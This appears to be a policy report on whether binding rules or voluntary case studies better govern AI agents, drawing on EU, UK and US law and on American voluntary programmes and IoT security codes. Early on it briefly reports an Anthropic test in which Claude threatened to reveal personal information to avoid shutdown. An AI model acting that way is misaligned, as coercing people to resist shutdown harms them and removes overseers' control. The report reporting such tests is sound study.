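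The Act's performance requirements for high-risk systems can also be hard to apply to agents. Accuracy is easy to define for software that reads scanned forms, because each answer is right or wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance while balancing efficiency, fairness and local policy, where there is often no single correct decision. An agent can also reach the right goal by unacceptable means. In another Anthropic test, set in a simulated company, Claude threatened to reveal personal information to avoid being shut down.

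The criticism applies to some agents more than others. Accuracy works well for an invoice agent, because a tester can measure how often it pays the right amount to the right supplier, but badly for an open-ended assistant with access to email, files and a bank account.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act contains little about malicious use of agents, handles privacy poorly when one agent moves between personal and work settings, and neglects fair access to agents' benefits. They consider its human oversight rules unsuited to systems meant to run largely without people. They doubt that regulators have the expertise and money to supervise agents, and worry that companies have too much influence over the standards that will apply to them.

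The article is a legal analysis with no evidence from enforcement of the high-risk duties, because those duties have not begun. It concentrates on agents that are both high-risk and built on a model with systemic risk, which face the most rules. An ordinary office agent would face even fewer. Its proposed remedy is better supervision with less reliance on companies' own disclosures, which does not support replacing duties with case studies.

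### Existing law in Britain and the United States

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. On 30 October 2026, its four main digital regulators published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individuals. The statement creates no new duties, but it makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody knew existing duties applied.

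Consumer law is probably the clearest case. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), by the law firm Cripps, reports Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) guidance that consumer protection law applies to agents dealing with consumers just as it does to humans. If a shop's agent invents a refund policy, the same law applies to the shop as if an employee had invented it. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaching consumer law, without first going to court.

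Data protection law fits AI agents less well. It gives different duties to a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. *When AI Acts*, from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, notes that one company may supply an agent's model, another the software that coordinates it, and others its tools and data. Each use of an agent may need a new analysis of who is responsible, even if the companies already have contracts covering the model.

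According to the DRCF (2026), the regulators' letter to ministers of 16 November sets out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' "engagement has not been consistently early or open", and adds that no senior minister has published a position on how agents may use public services on a citizen's behalf.

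The EU may tighten its consumer law too. The Commission's Digital Fairness Act, proposed in November 2026, is meant to deal with manipulative design, addictive features and unfair profiling online. It will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

In the United States, some of the most useful rules for agents are state laws about responsibility. Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 similarly bars firms accused of breaching consumer protection law from arguing in their defense that generative AI committed the breach.

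The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a much older law, may matter most in everyday business. It dates from 1999, and almost every US state has adopted it. It provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A wholesaler whose agent orders ten times too much stock could therefore be bound by the order.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime, among other things. The intent requirement protects honest firms, but it also means the ban doesn't cover careless ones, which include many of the weakest firms.

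These state laws determine who is liable for the harm, but none requires an approval step. Firms choose their own precautions, so the laws' effect on firms with weak ones depends on whether victims or state officials bring cases.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) covers AI regulation in six jurisdictions and how far regimes reach across the "governed loop". The loop runs through eight layers: source data, retrieval, the model, memory, reasoning, tools, action and the new data that the action creates. Checking laws against these layers can reveal gaps, such as a regime that regulates the data an agent reads but not the payment it makes.

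However, a rating of a law's reach can show little about how well the law protects people. A law that reached all eight layers but had no inspectors would rate above Britain's payment rules, which reach only one or two layers but return money to customers. The rating also depends on how the raters divide an agent into layers, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their vocabulary is their own rather than an established taxonomy.

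### The argument over binding rules

Supporters of binding rules are concerned first with people who have no say in how a firm uses AI. The European Commission argues that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected job applicant may be unable to tell whether the rejection was unfair. The applicant also cannot simply choose an employer with better controls. A binding duty applies to careful and careless employers alike, so a firm that pays for safeguards need not worry that a rival will save money by skipping them.

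A rule can apply to AI agents without mentioning them. Payments law applies when money moves, and consumer law when a business misleads a customer, whatever software they use. Opponents of binding requirements argue that nobody can impose equal duties on a category that nobody can define, and the Commission acknowledges that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently. Its broader claim that the definition of an AI system covers agents is also open to question, as MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reported after the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, set out the Commission's initial view. The definitional problem is much more serious for the AI Act's high-risk category than for payments or consumer law, because the high-risk duties depend on an intended purpose that a user can change in a minute.

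Missing standards strengthen the opponents' case. The EU has admitted that firms faced a heavier burden than expected because the standards were late, and small firms would find it hardest to work out on their own what "appropriate" robustness means. A detailed case study could help them now, but without a standard, the regulator choosing it also has no agreed way to tell whether its controls are good enough. The delay also means that people exposed to high-risk recruitment and credit systems will wait 16 months longer for protection.

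Opponents also worry about fixing rules too early. The AI Act's treatment of accuracy suggests that this worry is justified, and lawmakers had to amend the high-risk regime before it applied. But the same amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps less than two years after the Act entered into force, which shows that legislation can move quickly. The American law on electronic agents has lasted since 1999 because it settles who is bound by a transaction without specifying the technology. Rules that specify technical controls carry the greatest risk of lock-in.

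The dispute over enforcement is harder to settle. Fines under the AI Act reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, can also inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. But for small and medium-sized firms the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. A company with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000 for a breach in the 3% category, and only if it is investigated.

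Responsibility for investigating is also divided. If the company that trained the model also sells the agent, the AI Office usually supervises it. If another company builds the agent, a national authority usually supervises the agent while the AI Office supervises the model. In both cases, a national authority would normally supervise the wholesaler that uses the agent.

Campaigners for strong rules share some of these doubts. Uuk describes an open letter from three policy organisations, including The Future Society, where Gardhouse and Oueslati work. The signatories want the AI Act fully enforced, but object that its most demanding obligations rely on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents occurred, where they affected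 the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. These questions are more useful than the ones most case studies answer, but the companies' answers will also need checking.

Supporters also want injured people to have a remedy. The AI Act lets people complain to an authority, but it does not itself create a claim for compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will help some of them. It treats software as a product, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data. A company that loses money because an agent paid the wrong supplier would not be covered. It would probably have to rely on its contract with the provider, which a small customer may have had little chance to negotiate.

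## Why would one firm's published practice change another firm's behaviour?

A firm can legally ignore a published example, but it may still have several reasons to copy another company's controls. American programmes that honour exemplary factories and workplaces have tested some of these reasons since 1982, and the results have been less encouraging than the theory.

### Reasons to copy

Copying a practice usually takes less work than inventing one. If the wholesaler wants a person to approve its agent's payments, it must decide which payments need approval, what the clerk should see and who takes over when the clerk is ill. Another company's published answers could save it weeks of trial and error.

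Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, built a theory of government on this kind of learning. Local bodies would work out their own solutions, and regional or national bodies would require them to share what they learned with others facing similar problems. Zaring (2006), in *Best Practices*, explains that Dorf and Sabel also expect agencies to set rolling standards, under which every firm must use a process at least as effective as the best one the agency has found so far. A regulator that only publishes voluntary case studies has adopted the information sharing but not the requirements that reach reluctant firms.

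Zaring doubts that even the full plan would work as intended. He asks where the pressure for constant improvement would come from, and suspects that few officials feel able to depart from a practice once an agency has called it the best.

An example can also change what managers regard as normal. A finance director who reads that similar companies check every payment above £5,000 may find it awkward to explain why hers does not. In what Zaring calls horizontal modelling, regulated bodies devise ways to meet a vague requirement, an agency publicises some of them, and others copy. He argues that these practices have a strong influence even though they are formally voluntary. American officials liked the method. In 1980 the term "best practices" appeared three times in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and in 2004 it appeared 300 times. But this count is no evidence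 that firms changed anything.

Because newcomers copy what others already do, often without checking whether it works, a mediocre practice can spread as easily as a good one. Zaring concludes that the method produces common practices rather than ideal ones, and considers it most useful where uniformity matters more than the exact content. It might suit a shared format for agents to identify themselves to banks, but it is less suited to deciding which tasks an agent may do alone, because the answer depends on the firm. A hospital that copied Dayos's tiers for IT requests would also copy the doubtful assumption that a password reset is easy to reverse.

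Much of Zaring's evidence comes from public bodies. In one of his main cases, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to oversee states' efforts to devise ways to reduce polluted run-off from fields and cities. The EPA collects the states' methods and shares them with other states, sometimes with money to encourage adoption. Published practice probably has less influence between rival firms, because a company may lose an advantage when a competitor copies it, while a state loses little when its neighbour copies its approach to run-off.

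Competition can also spread a known safeguard. If buyers prefer firms that have it, rivals have to adopt it to keep their customers. This works only if buyers care about the safeguard and can tell firms that have it from firms that only claim to. A large customer might send an auditor, but the small suppliers whose invoices the agent pays will never see the approval screen.

Some firms may copy a published practice because they expect it to become a rule. Zaring describes a two-step process in which agencies first develop a practice informally and later adopt it more formally, by which time it is largely settled. A firm that foresees this can save money by building the control early. It also has a reason to get its own method into the regulator's collection, since a rule modelled on that method might be expensive for its competitors but would cost the firm nothing.

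Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that sanctions can make persuasion more effective even if the regulator seldom uses them. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base. If a firm does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then prosecution and finally the loss of a licence, and it moves back down when the firm cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that starting with punishment would waste money and antagonise firms that would have cooperated anyway. If they are right that sanctions strengthen persuasion, the FCA's examples of poor practice should influence reluctant firms more than IMDA's case studies do, provided that the FCA's supervisors notice those firms.

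### Reasons copying may fail

Firms can copy a good control without paying to develop it. Such free riding benefits the public once the control exists, but it gives the firm that developed the control a reason to publish an outline and keep the most useful details to itself. This may be why Tencent gave no figures on how well CodeBuddy's monitoring works.

Lawyers may also discourage companies from being candid. Zaring cites the legal scholar Susan Sturm, who found that lawyers advise American employers against collecting data that could reveal racial or gender problems, because a plaintiff could use the data against them. A company that publishes how often its agent pays the wrong supplier takes a similar risk.

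Free riding can also happen within a group. If forty companies share a label, each benefits from the label's reputation, so one member can save the cost of the safeguards by skipping them and rely on the other thirty-nine to keep customers' trust.

A firm may also adopt a practice only on paper, for example by adding an approval step and letting staff approve everything unread. This is the easiest way to respond to social pressure, and an outsider who sees only the firm's written policy would struggle to detect it. Regulators may encourage it if they count how many firms have a policy but never test whether staff follow it.

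### Why a gap between firms proves little

Even if none of these problems arose, a regulator could easily misread the results, because it showcases firms that were already good. In a hypothetical industry of 100 firms, each firm has a score out of ten for how well it supervises its agents. The regulator features ten firms that each score 8. The other 90 average 4, and the ten weakest each score 1.

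| Situation | Featured firms' average | Other firms' average | Gap | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Nobody changes | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 firms rise by 2, but none of the ten weakest do | 8 | 4.67 | 3.33 | 1 |
| 30 firms rise by 2, including the ten weakest | 8 | 4.67 | 3.33 | 3 |

If no firm changes its behaviour, the regulator can still truthfully announce that featured firms score twice as high as the rest, but that gap, 8 against 4, is entirely a selection effect. If 30 of the 90 other firms each improve by 2 points, the average for the 90 rises by 0.67 and the gap narrows to 3.33. The programme has worked, but a regulator that measures success by the gap would record a decline.

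The last two rows differ only in the lowest score, so a regulator that publishes only averages could not tell whether it had raised the floor. (The last row assumes that no other firm scores below 3.)

### Performance Track

The EPA launched its National Environmental Performance Track in 2000 to reward businesses that did more than environmental law required. To join, a facility had to have a clean compliance record and a formal system for managing its environmental effects, set goals beyond its legal duties, and engage with its local community. In return, the EPA praised it publicly, made it a low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some administrative requirements. Officials described members as top performers and hoped the program would improve environmental performance across the country.

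*Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) examined whether members deserved the description. The EPA admitted 783 of 1,044 applicants (75%), often after helping them correct their applications. The 29-page application form asked about each applicant's systems, achievements and plans, but the agency collected no comparable information from facilities that had not applied, so it could not tell whether members were better than those facilities.

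Other data were mixed. The EPA's inspector general compared a random selection of members with their industries' averages. Of 27 facilities, 22 released fewer toxic chemicals than average, but 13 of 35 had worse than average compliance records. Consultants working for Coglianese and Nash then ranked 129 members by the health risk from their chemical releases. Only about 20% fell in the best quarter of all facilities that report such releases, and about 65% fell in the worse half. The ranking did not adjust for size, so a large, well-run plant could score badly. It does not support the claim that members were the best, though it also does not show that they were careless.

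Coglianese and Nash matched five members with five similar plants that had never applied, to find out what did distinguish members. Each pair was in the same industry and had comparable workforces, compliance records and surrounding communities. All ten plants had some form of environmental management system, and nine had reduced their toxic releases. Managers at the member plants called joining an easy decision because their plants already did most of what the programme required. They valued recognition and good relations with regulators, and their bosses supported them. Managers at the other plants cared about compliance and avoiding accidents but saw little point in a public award.

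Five pairs are too few to settle the matter, but a survey of facilities in four industries supported the same conclusion. About 75% of the Performance Track facilities that answered took part in at least one other voluntary programme, compared with 31% of the other respondents. Performance Track facilities also reported going beyond the law in more areas, averaging 4.7 out of nine compared with 3.4, although nobody checked these reports. Coglianese and Nash describe members as organisational "extroverts". The EPA partly funded their research, which makes their unfavourable conclusion a little more persuasive.

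The same tendency probably affects IMDA's collection of case studies, because a company that enjoys dealing with regulators is more likely to volunteer than an equally careful company that doesn't. Readers can't tell from the collection whether a missing company is careless or just dislikes dealing with regulators.

Performance Track also provides a clear example of firms adopting a practice only on paper. In 2003 EPA staff visited 24 member facilities and found substandard management systems at 15 of them, although the application process had rarely uncovered such problems. The agency asked some facilities to withdraw and began to require an independent assessor to certify each applicant's system. Such problems then became less common. A regulator that publishes case studies should therefore visit the firms first.

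The programme did little for weak firms directly. Its entry rules excluded companies with serious recent violations, and compliance problems were the most common recorded reason for keeping applicants out. It was also too small to affect industry as a whole. When the EPA closed it in 2009, it had 547 members, less than 0.1% of the roughly 700,000 American facilities that needed environmental permits.

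Bigger rewards would probably not have solved this. Coglianese and Nash found that agencies fear embarrassment if they reward an undeserving company, so they attach stricter entry conditions to better rewards, and the conditions deter more firms than the rewards attract. North Carolina's programme fits this pattern. In 2011 its easiest level had 97 members, while the two more demanding levels had little more than a dozen each. The easiest level also offered facilities a mentor from the top level, which is closer to a real method for spreading good practice than an award is. But a scheme that weak firms are willing to join is likely to require little of them.

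### The Voluntary Protection Programs

The EPA modelled Performance Track on the Voluntary Protection Programs, which still exist. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, set them up in 1982. They recognise worksites with strong safety systems and injury rates below their industry's average. OSHA visits each applicant before approval and exempts members from routine inspections, though it still inspects after deaths, serious injuries and workers' complaints.

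The results look impressive on paper. OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates* covers 1,006 federally supervised sites outside construction, with more than 308,000 employees. Their rates of recorded injuries and illnesses were, on average, 53% below their industry averages. OSHA estimates that these sites "avoided" 3,605 cases.

That calculation subtracts the number of cases the sites had from the number they would have had at their industries' average rates. The result would be large even if membership had no effect, because a site needs a low rate to join and is supposed to leave if it cannot keep its rate down. The gap of 4 in the hypothetical industry arose the same way. To show that the scheme prevents injuries, OSHA would need to compare members with similar sites that did not join.

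In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that OSHA had made no such comparison. OSHA had hired the polling company Gallup to evaluate the scheme after an earlier GAO recommendation. Gallup sent questionnaires to the federally supervised sites, but only 34% completed them, and nobody validated their answers. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) concluded that Gallup's findings were neither reliable nor valid.

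The injury rates were also doubtful. GAO took a random sample of 184 sites and compared the rates they reported with those OSHA's staff had noted during visits. The figures differed at 35% of the sites with enough data to compare. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7 cases per 100 full-time workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the scheme's requirements to discourage them from reporting injuries. If that was common, the award improved the statistics at some sites by causing injuries to go unreported.

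GAO found that OSHA was slow to remove members that no longer qualified. In 2007, 12% of member sites had at least one three-year injury or illness rate above their industry's average. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. OSHA let 17 of those sites stay until their next scheduled review, including one where three workers had died in separate incidents. Another kept Star status, the highest, after inspectors cited it for ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious.

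These failures occurred while the scheme was growing quickly. OSHA gave its regional offices targets for new members, and the number of sites rose from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. The share of sites with fewer than 100 workers also rose, from 28% to 39%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the scheme was reaching smaller and perhaps weaker employers. Part of the growth came from the Postal Service, whose small post offices belong to a very large organisation with its own safety staff.

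The Labor Department's Office of Inspector General later found similar weaknesses, concluding in *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) that OSHA's controls were not sufficient to ensure that only exemplary worksites stayed in the program. The auditors found that 13% of the employers they reviewed had above-average injury rates or had been cited for safety violations, and that OSHA had let most of these employers stay, without regular inspections, for up to six more years.

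Follow-up after deaths seems to have improved. According to the Department of Labor OIG (2017), 23 of 1,410 participants reported a death or catastrophe between July 2013 and September 2016. OSHA's staff dealt with all 23 appropriately, but the staff could not be sure they had followed up on every case involving contract workers.

The scheme is unlikely to help the floor much by letting inspectors skip exemplary sites and spend more time on dangerous ones. In 2013 about 2,300 of more than eight million American worksites were members, or roughly 0.03%. Each initial review took three to five people about four days, or 12 to 20 person-days, although OSHA used trained volunteers from other member sites for some of the work. Those volunteers, and the mentoring that members offer newcomers, are probably a better argument for the scheme than the time it saves inspectors, because they bring safety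 managers into direct contact with other workplaces.

OSHA revised its Voluntary Protection Programs in June 2026. J. J. Keller's *OSHA updates VPP policy* (2026) reports that members must now follow seven core elements of a safety programme, including coordination with contractors and staffing agencies. The participants' association expects this to strengthen employers' safety systems nationwide, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026). OSHA has also added an "Elite" level for sites that have kept Star status for at least 15 consecutive years and meet other criteria. This may please loyal members, but it gives extra recognition to the workplaces that need the least help.

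### Responsible Care

The chemical industry is a different test, because its companies ran the programme themselves. The main American trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes on pollution, accident prevention and other subjects. For many years the association did not require outside audits, and it was reluctant to expel members.

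In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used US government data on toxic releases to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that were dirtier than others in their part of the industry were also more likely to join. This is adverse selection, which has also affected online privacy seals. A company with a poor record has more to gain from a respectable label, and this label was easy to keep.

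Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger returned to the question in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data from 1988 to 2001 and statistical methods designed to account for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that plants owned by members emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Their method depends on finding something that influences whether a company joins but does not otherwise affect its pollution, and critics can question that choice. Still, two studies using different methods found that membership did not make companies cleaner than their competitors.

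In a companion study, however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. One possible explanation is that routine emissions harm mainly the neighbours, whereas an explosion is expensive for the company and embarrasses the whole industry, so members had reason to follow the safety codes and learn from each other. If so, voluntary examples work better for controls that protect the firm itself. The wholesaler would then copy a safeguard against fraudulent payments more readily than one that protects job applicants from an unfair screening agent.

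The association began to require independent certification in the mid-2000s, after the years these studies cover, so their results describe Responsible Care without outside audits. Audits can make it harder for a company to adopt the codes only on paper. But this kind of certification checks a company's management system, and a plant with an orderly system can still have high emissions. Coglianese and Nash note that researchers disagree about whether certifying environmental management systems improves performance, even though certification did reduce the problems the EPA found at Performance Track's members.

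### Benefits that escape measurement

Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell argue in *Environmental Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* (2007) that if a voluntary programme spreads useful information, non-members can use it too. Researchers who compare members with non-members will then find little difference, even if the programme has helped both.

This error could be large. Suppose that in the hypothetical industry, the programme raised the ten featured firms from 8 to 9 and led 30 others to improve by 2 points each. Its true effect is 70 points, with 10 among the featured firms and 60 among the rest. A researcher who used the other 90 firms as a comparison group would subtract their average gain of 0.67 from the featured firms' gain of 1, leaving 0.33 points for each of the ten firms. That is about 3 points in total, less than a twentieth of the real benefit.

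This is a serious objection to the usual way of evaluating such programmes, and it applies especially to published case studies, which are meant to help firms that are not in them. It does not easily explain the pollution results for Responsible Care, though. Spillovers could make members look no better than non-members, but they could make members look worse only if non-members gained more from the programme than members did.

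Coglianese and Nash also looked for signs that Performance Track had influenced outsiders. In their survey, 52% of respondents from non-member facilities had never heard of it, and another 26% knew only a little about it. They find it hard to imagine that the programme had much effect on companies whose environmental managers barely knew about it.

Their evidence makes large spillovers unlikely but does not rule them out, because a manager might learn a method from a consultant, a trade association or an equipment supplier and never know that it came from a government programme. For AI agents, the supplier may be the most promising route. If a provider reads a case study and adds a default payment limit to its invoice agent, every customer gets the limit, including companies that have never read a regulator's publication. A regulator could look for this effect by asking providers which defaults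 they have changed and why, then checking how many customers have switched them off.

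## Did voluntary cybersecurity codes raise the floor?

Cybersecurity allows a closer comparison than the American award programmes do, because governments have sometimes recommended a set of controls to an industry and later made some of them compulsory. Britain did this for smart home devices, and the United States did it for pipelines. The US Department of Defense instead added outside checks to a legal duty its contractors already had to protect sensitive data. Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic security, has stayed mostly voluntary. Only the British device code has yearly counts from before and after a law took effect. Judging by those counts, the law seems to have changed what makers published, mainly among better-known brands.

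### Britain's code for connected devices

In October 2018 the UK government published a Code of Practice for internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras, baby monitors and washing machines. The government treated three of the code's thirteen guidelines as priorities. Devices should not share a default password. Makers should publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report security flaws, and act on the reports. They should also keep software updated and state how long updates will continue.

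The password guideline addressed a known problem. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai spread through cameras and routers by trying common default passwords. Its operators used the hijacked devices to overwhelm Dyn, an internet services company, which took Twitter, Netflix and PayPal offline.

By 2021 only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the code, according to *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), an impact assessment by DCMS, the ministry then responsible for digital policy. A firm can follow the code without pledging, so this count understates adoption. But product tests were not much more encouraging. The consumer organisation Which? examined 253 connected products between October 2019 and January 2021, and found default passwords in about 10% and clear information on how long updates would last for only four.

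DCMS blamed weak incentives. Researchers at the University of California estimated that the attack on Dyn cost the owners of the hijacked devices about $115,000 in electricity and bandwidth. Estimates of the number of devices range from 100,000 to 600,000, so the average owner lost between 20 cents and a little over a dollar, and most of the damage fell on other people. Buyers also cannot see how secure a device is. In a survey, 72% of those who did not rank security among their main considerations said they expected it to be built in. A maker that followed the code therefore spent money on something its customers could not see and often assumed they had. The wholesaler choosing between two invoice agents has much the same difficulty as these buyers.

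DCMS's central estimate of the net benefit over ten years was £3.7 million for a voluntary security label and £6.8 billion for a law. These forecasts depend on officials' assumptions. Officials assumed that only makers already meeting the standard would use a voluntary label, and put their share at 1.8%, roughly the three pledges out of 170 makers. Low uptake explains only a small part of the gap, because the central estimate for a compulsory label, with 90% of makers eventually earning a good one, was still only about £1.1 billion. Officials expected 10% of buyers to switch to products with a good label in the first year, rising to 19% in the tenth, but assumed that the law would halve the number of cyber crime incidents. Because the law's larger effect was assumed, the calculation adds no evidence that a law works better.

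The UK government acknowledged in its *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* that it had encouraged a voluntary approach, and concluded that "decisive action is needed". Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its security requirements took effect on 29 April 2024. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, which enforces the Act, lists three subjects in its guidance, *Regulations*: passwords, information on how to report security issues, and information on the minimum period for security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

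The code recommended that makers provide timely updates. The law requires them only to state how long they will provide updates, so a maker that promises a single year complies.

Just before the law took effect, the government commissioned a survey of makers, published as DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024). Only 33 of the 394 makers identified took part, and some were reluctant because they feared the consequences of admitting non-compliance. Of the 33, 19 said they had a public contact for security reports covering all their products. The researchers looked for public evidence of such a contact at 70 companies and found it at only 24. A regulator relying on volunteers' own accounts would have overestimated how well the industry was complying.

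The makers and trade bodies consulted also found the requirements generally straightforward, except the one on update periods. If they were right, many firms had ignored the code for reasons other than difficulty, and more published examples would probably not have persuaded them to follow it.

### Counting the makers that accept reports

Since 2018, the IoT (Internet of Things) Security Foundation, an industry body, has published a yearly count of connected-device makers that offer a way to report security flaws. Researchers at the consultancy Copper Horse list the makers of best-selling connected products in popular retailers' online stores around the world, then search each maker's website for a way to report a flaw. Because the researchers check the websites themselves, they avoid the DSIT survey's problem of relying on makers' answers. But the count does not show whether makers act on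 the reports.

The share of consumer IoT makers with a vulnerability disclosure policy rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 27.1% in 2022, fell to 24.0% in 2023, then rose to 35.6% in 2024 and 40.5% in 2025 (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*).

Neve and Rogers (2024) explain in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* that the share fell in 2023 because the researchers enlarged the list from 332 makers to 446, and the larger list contained proportionately fewer with a policy. The lists for 2023 and 2024 are nearly the same, and between them the share rose by 11.6 percentage points, the largest rise in the series. The 2024 count was also the first after the Act took effect. A graph that ignores the change in the list suggests steady growth with no obvious effect from the law, because the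 trend on the original list pointed to about 35% in 2024, almost exactly what the enlarged list then showed.

The content of the policies is better evidence. The Act requires makers to tell anyone who reports a flaw when to expect an acknowledgement and progress updates. The researchers record which policies give these timelines.

| Year of count | Makers on the list | No policy | Policy without timelines | Policy with timelines |
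|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 446 | 339 | 65 | 42 |
| 2024 | 458 | 295 | 66 | 97 |
| 2025 | 491 | 292 | 63 | 136 |

Between 2023 and 2025 the number of makers with a policy rose by 92, and the number whose policy included timelines rose by 94, so almost all the growth was in the kind of policy the Act prescribes. Panesar and colleagues also found new policies that cite the Act, and some that sit in the legal section of a website, where a security researcher might not think to look. If firms had simply been copying good practice from each other, policies without timelines would probably have multiplied too.

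The list gives less evidence that the floor rose, because the number of makers with no policy barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Of the 423 makers on both lists, 24 gained a policy and five lost one. Another 68 makers joined the list, and only 16 of them (24%) had a policy, compared with 43% of the makers already there. Each year's newcomers lower the overall share, and each new group has to be persuaded to follow the code.

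The worldwide list includes makers that may sell nothing in Britain and so have no duty under the Act. In a second check, the researchers take the popular connected-device makers at several large retailers, now up to 15 at each, and calculate the share with a disclosure policy. The British retailers have their own legal duties under the Act.

| Retailers in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
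| United Kingdom | 56% | 73% | 86% |
| European Union | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| United States | 38% | 45% | 78% |

In the year the Act took effect, the British figure rose by 17 points, compared with 5 in the EU and 7 in the United States. This is what one would expect if the law had worked. The following year is harder to interpret, because the American figure rose by 32 points without any comparable federal duty.

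One possible reason is that a maker selling the same camera everywhere needs only one disclosure page, so American buyers also see the policy written for Britain. If so, comparing the two countries would understate the Act's effect, just as comparing members with non-members can understate the benefits of a voluntary programme. But other laws were pushing makers the same way. California has required reasonable security in connected devices since 2020, and the EU adopted its Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, with most duties applying from December 2027. The American samples were also small, with 64 makers in 2024 and 45 in 2025, and the researchers had changed how they chose them.

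Results were much worse on online marketplaces. Currys, John Lewis and Argos all scored 100% in 2025, but Amazon UK scored 60%. In the first two days after the law took effect, Which? checked 282 listings for wireless cameras and smart doorbells on Amazon, eBay and Temu, and judged that 248 (88%) broke the rule on update periods (*Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech*).

Established brands had done better. Which?'s *How long will your smart tech last?* reports that 76 of 128 brands (59%) had published a clear support period soon after the law came in. Another 18% had an unclear policy, and Which? found none for the remaining 23%. The earlier tests had found clear information for 1.6% of products. Because those tests counted products rather than brands, the improvement is not exactly 57 points, but the change of unit alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

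Some sellers are almost impossible to hold accountable. Panesar and colleagues found an unbranded GPS vehicle tracker on Walmart's website, which leaves a security researcher with nobody to contact and a regulator with nobody obvious to fine. The enforcement actions that OPSS published for October 2025 to March 2026 concern construction materials, toys and children's foaming soap, not the security of connected devices. OPSS may have settled some cases privately, but its published list gives obscure sellers little reason to worry.

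The counts also don't show which firms comply only on paper. The barbecue company Weber seems to have adopted its policy because of legislation, but it met the recommended response times for only 33% of reports, according to HackerOne, the platform that handles them. The fitness company Peloton's figure was 11%. Tefal, which makes kitchen appliances, printed a web address for reports in its manuals, but the page no longer loads.

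Of the 48 enterprise device makers that the researchers follow, 44 have a disclosure policy, although the British Act covers consumer products. The researchers selected these companies, so they may not be typical. Still, corporate buyers often have security staff who question suppliers, and that may partly substitute for the law that covers household goods. The trade association techUK reports that the government has proposed a code of practice for business devices too. A code may be more likely to work in that market, at least among suppliers whose customers check.

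### Pipelines before and after Colonial

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees the security of American pipelines. Until 2021 it relied on voluntary guidelines, inviting operators to identify their critical facilities and protect them more heavily.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had identified no critical facilities. The guidelines did not clearly define a critical facility, so an operator could avoid the stronger recommendations without openly rejecting them. This is probably the clearest sign in any of these cases that weak participants can avoid a voluntary scheme's recommendations.

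TSA was poorly placed to notice problems with its pipeline security guidelines. Its pipeline security branch had one full-time staff position in 2014 and six in 2018, according to E&E News' *TSA's oversight isn't ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*. The agency also had no process for deciding when to revise the guidelines, though it told GAO in April 2019 that it had introduced one.

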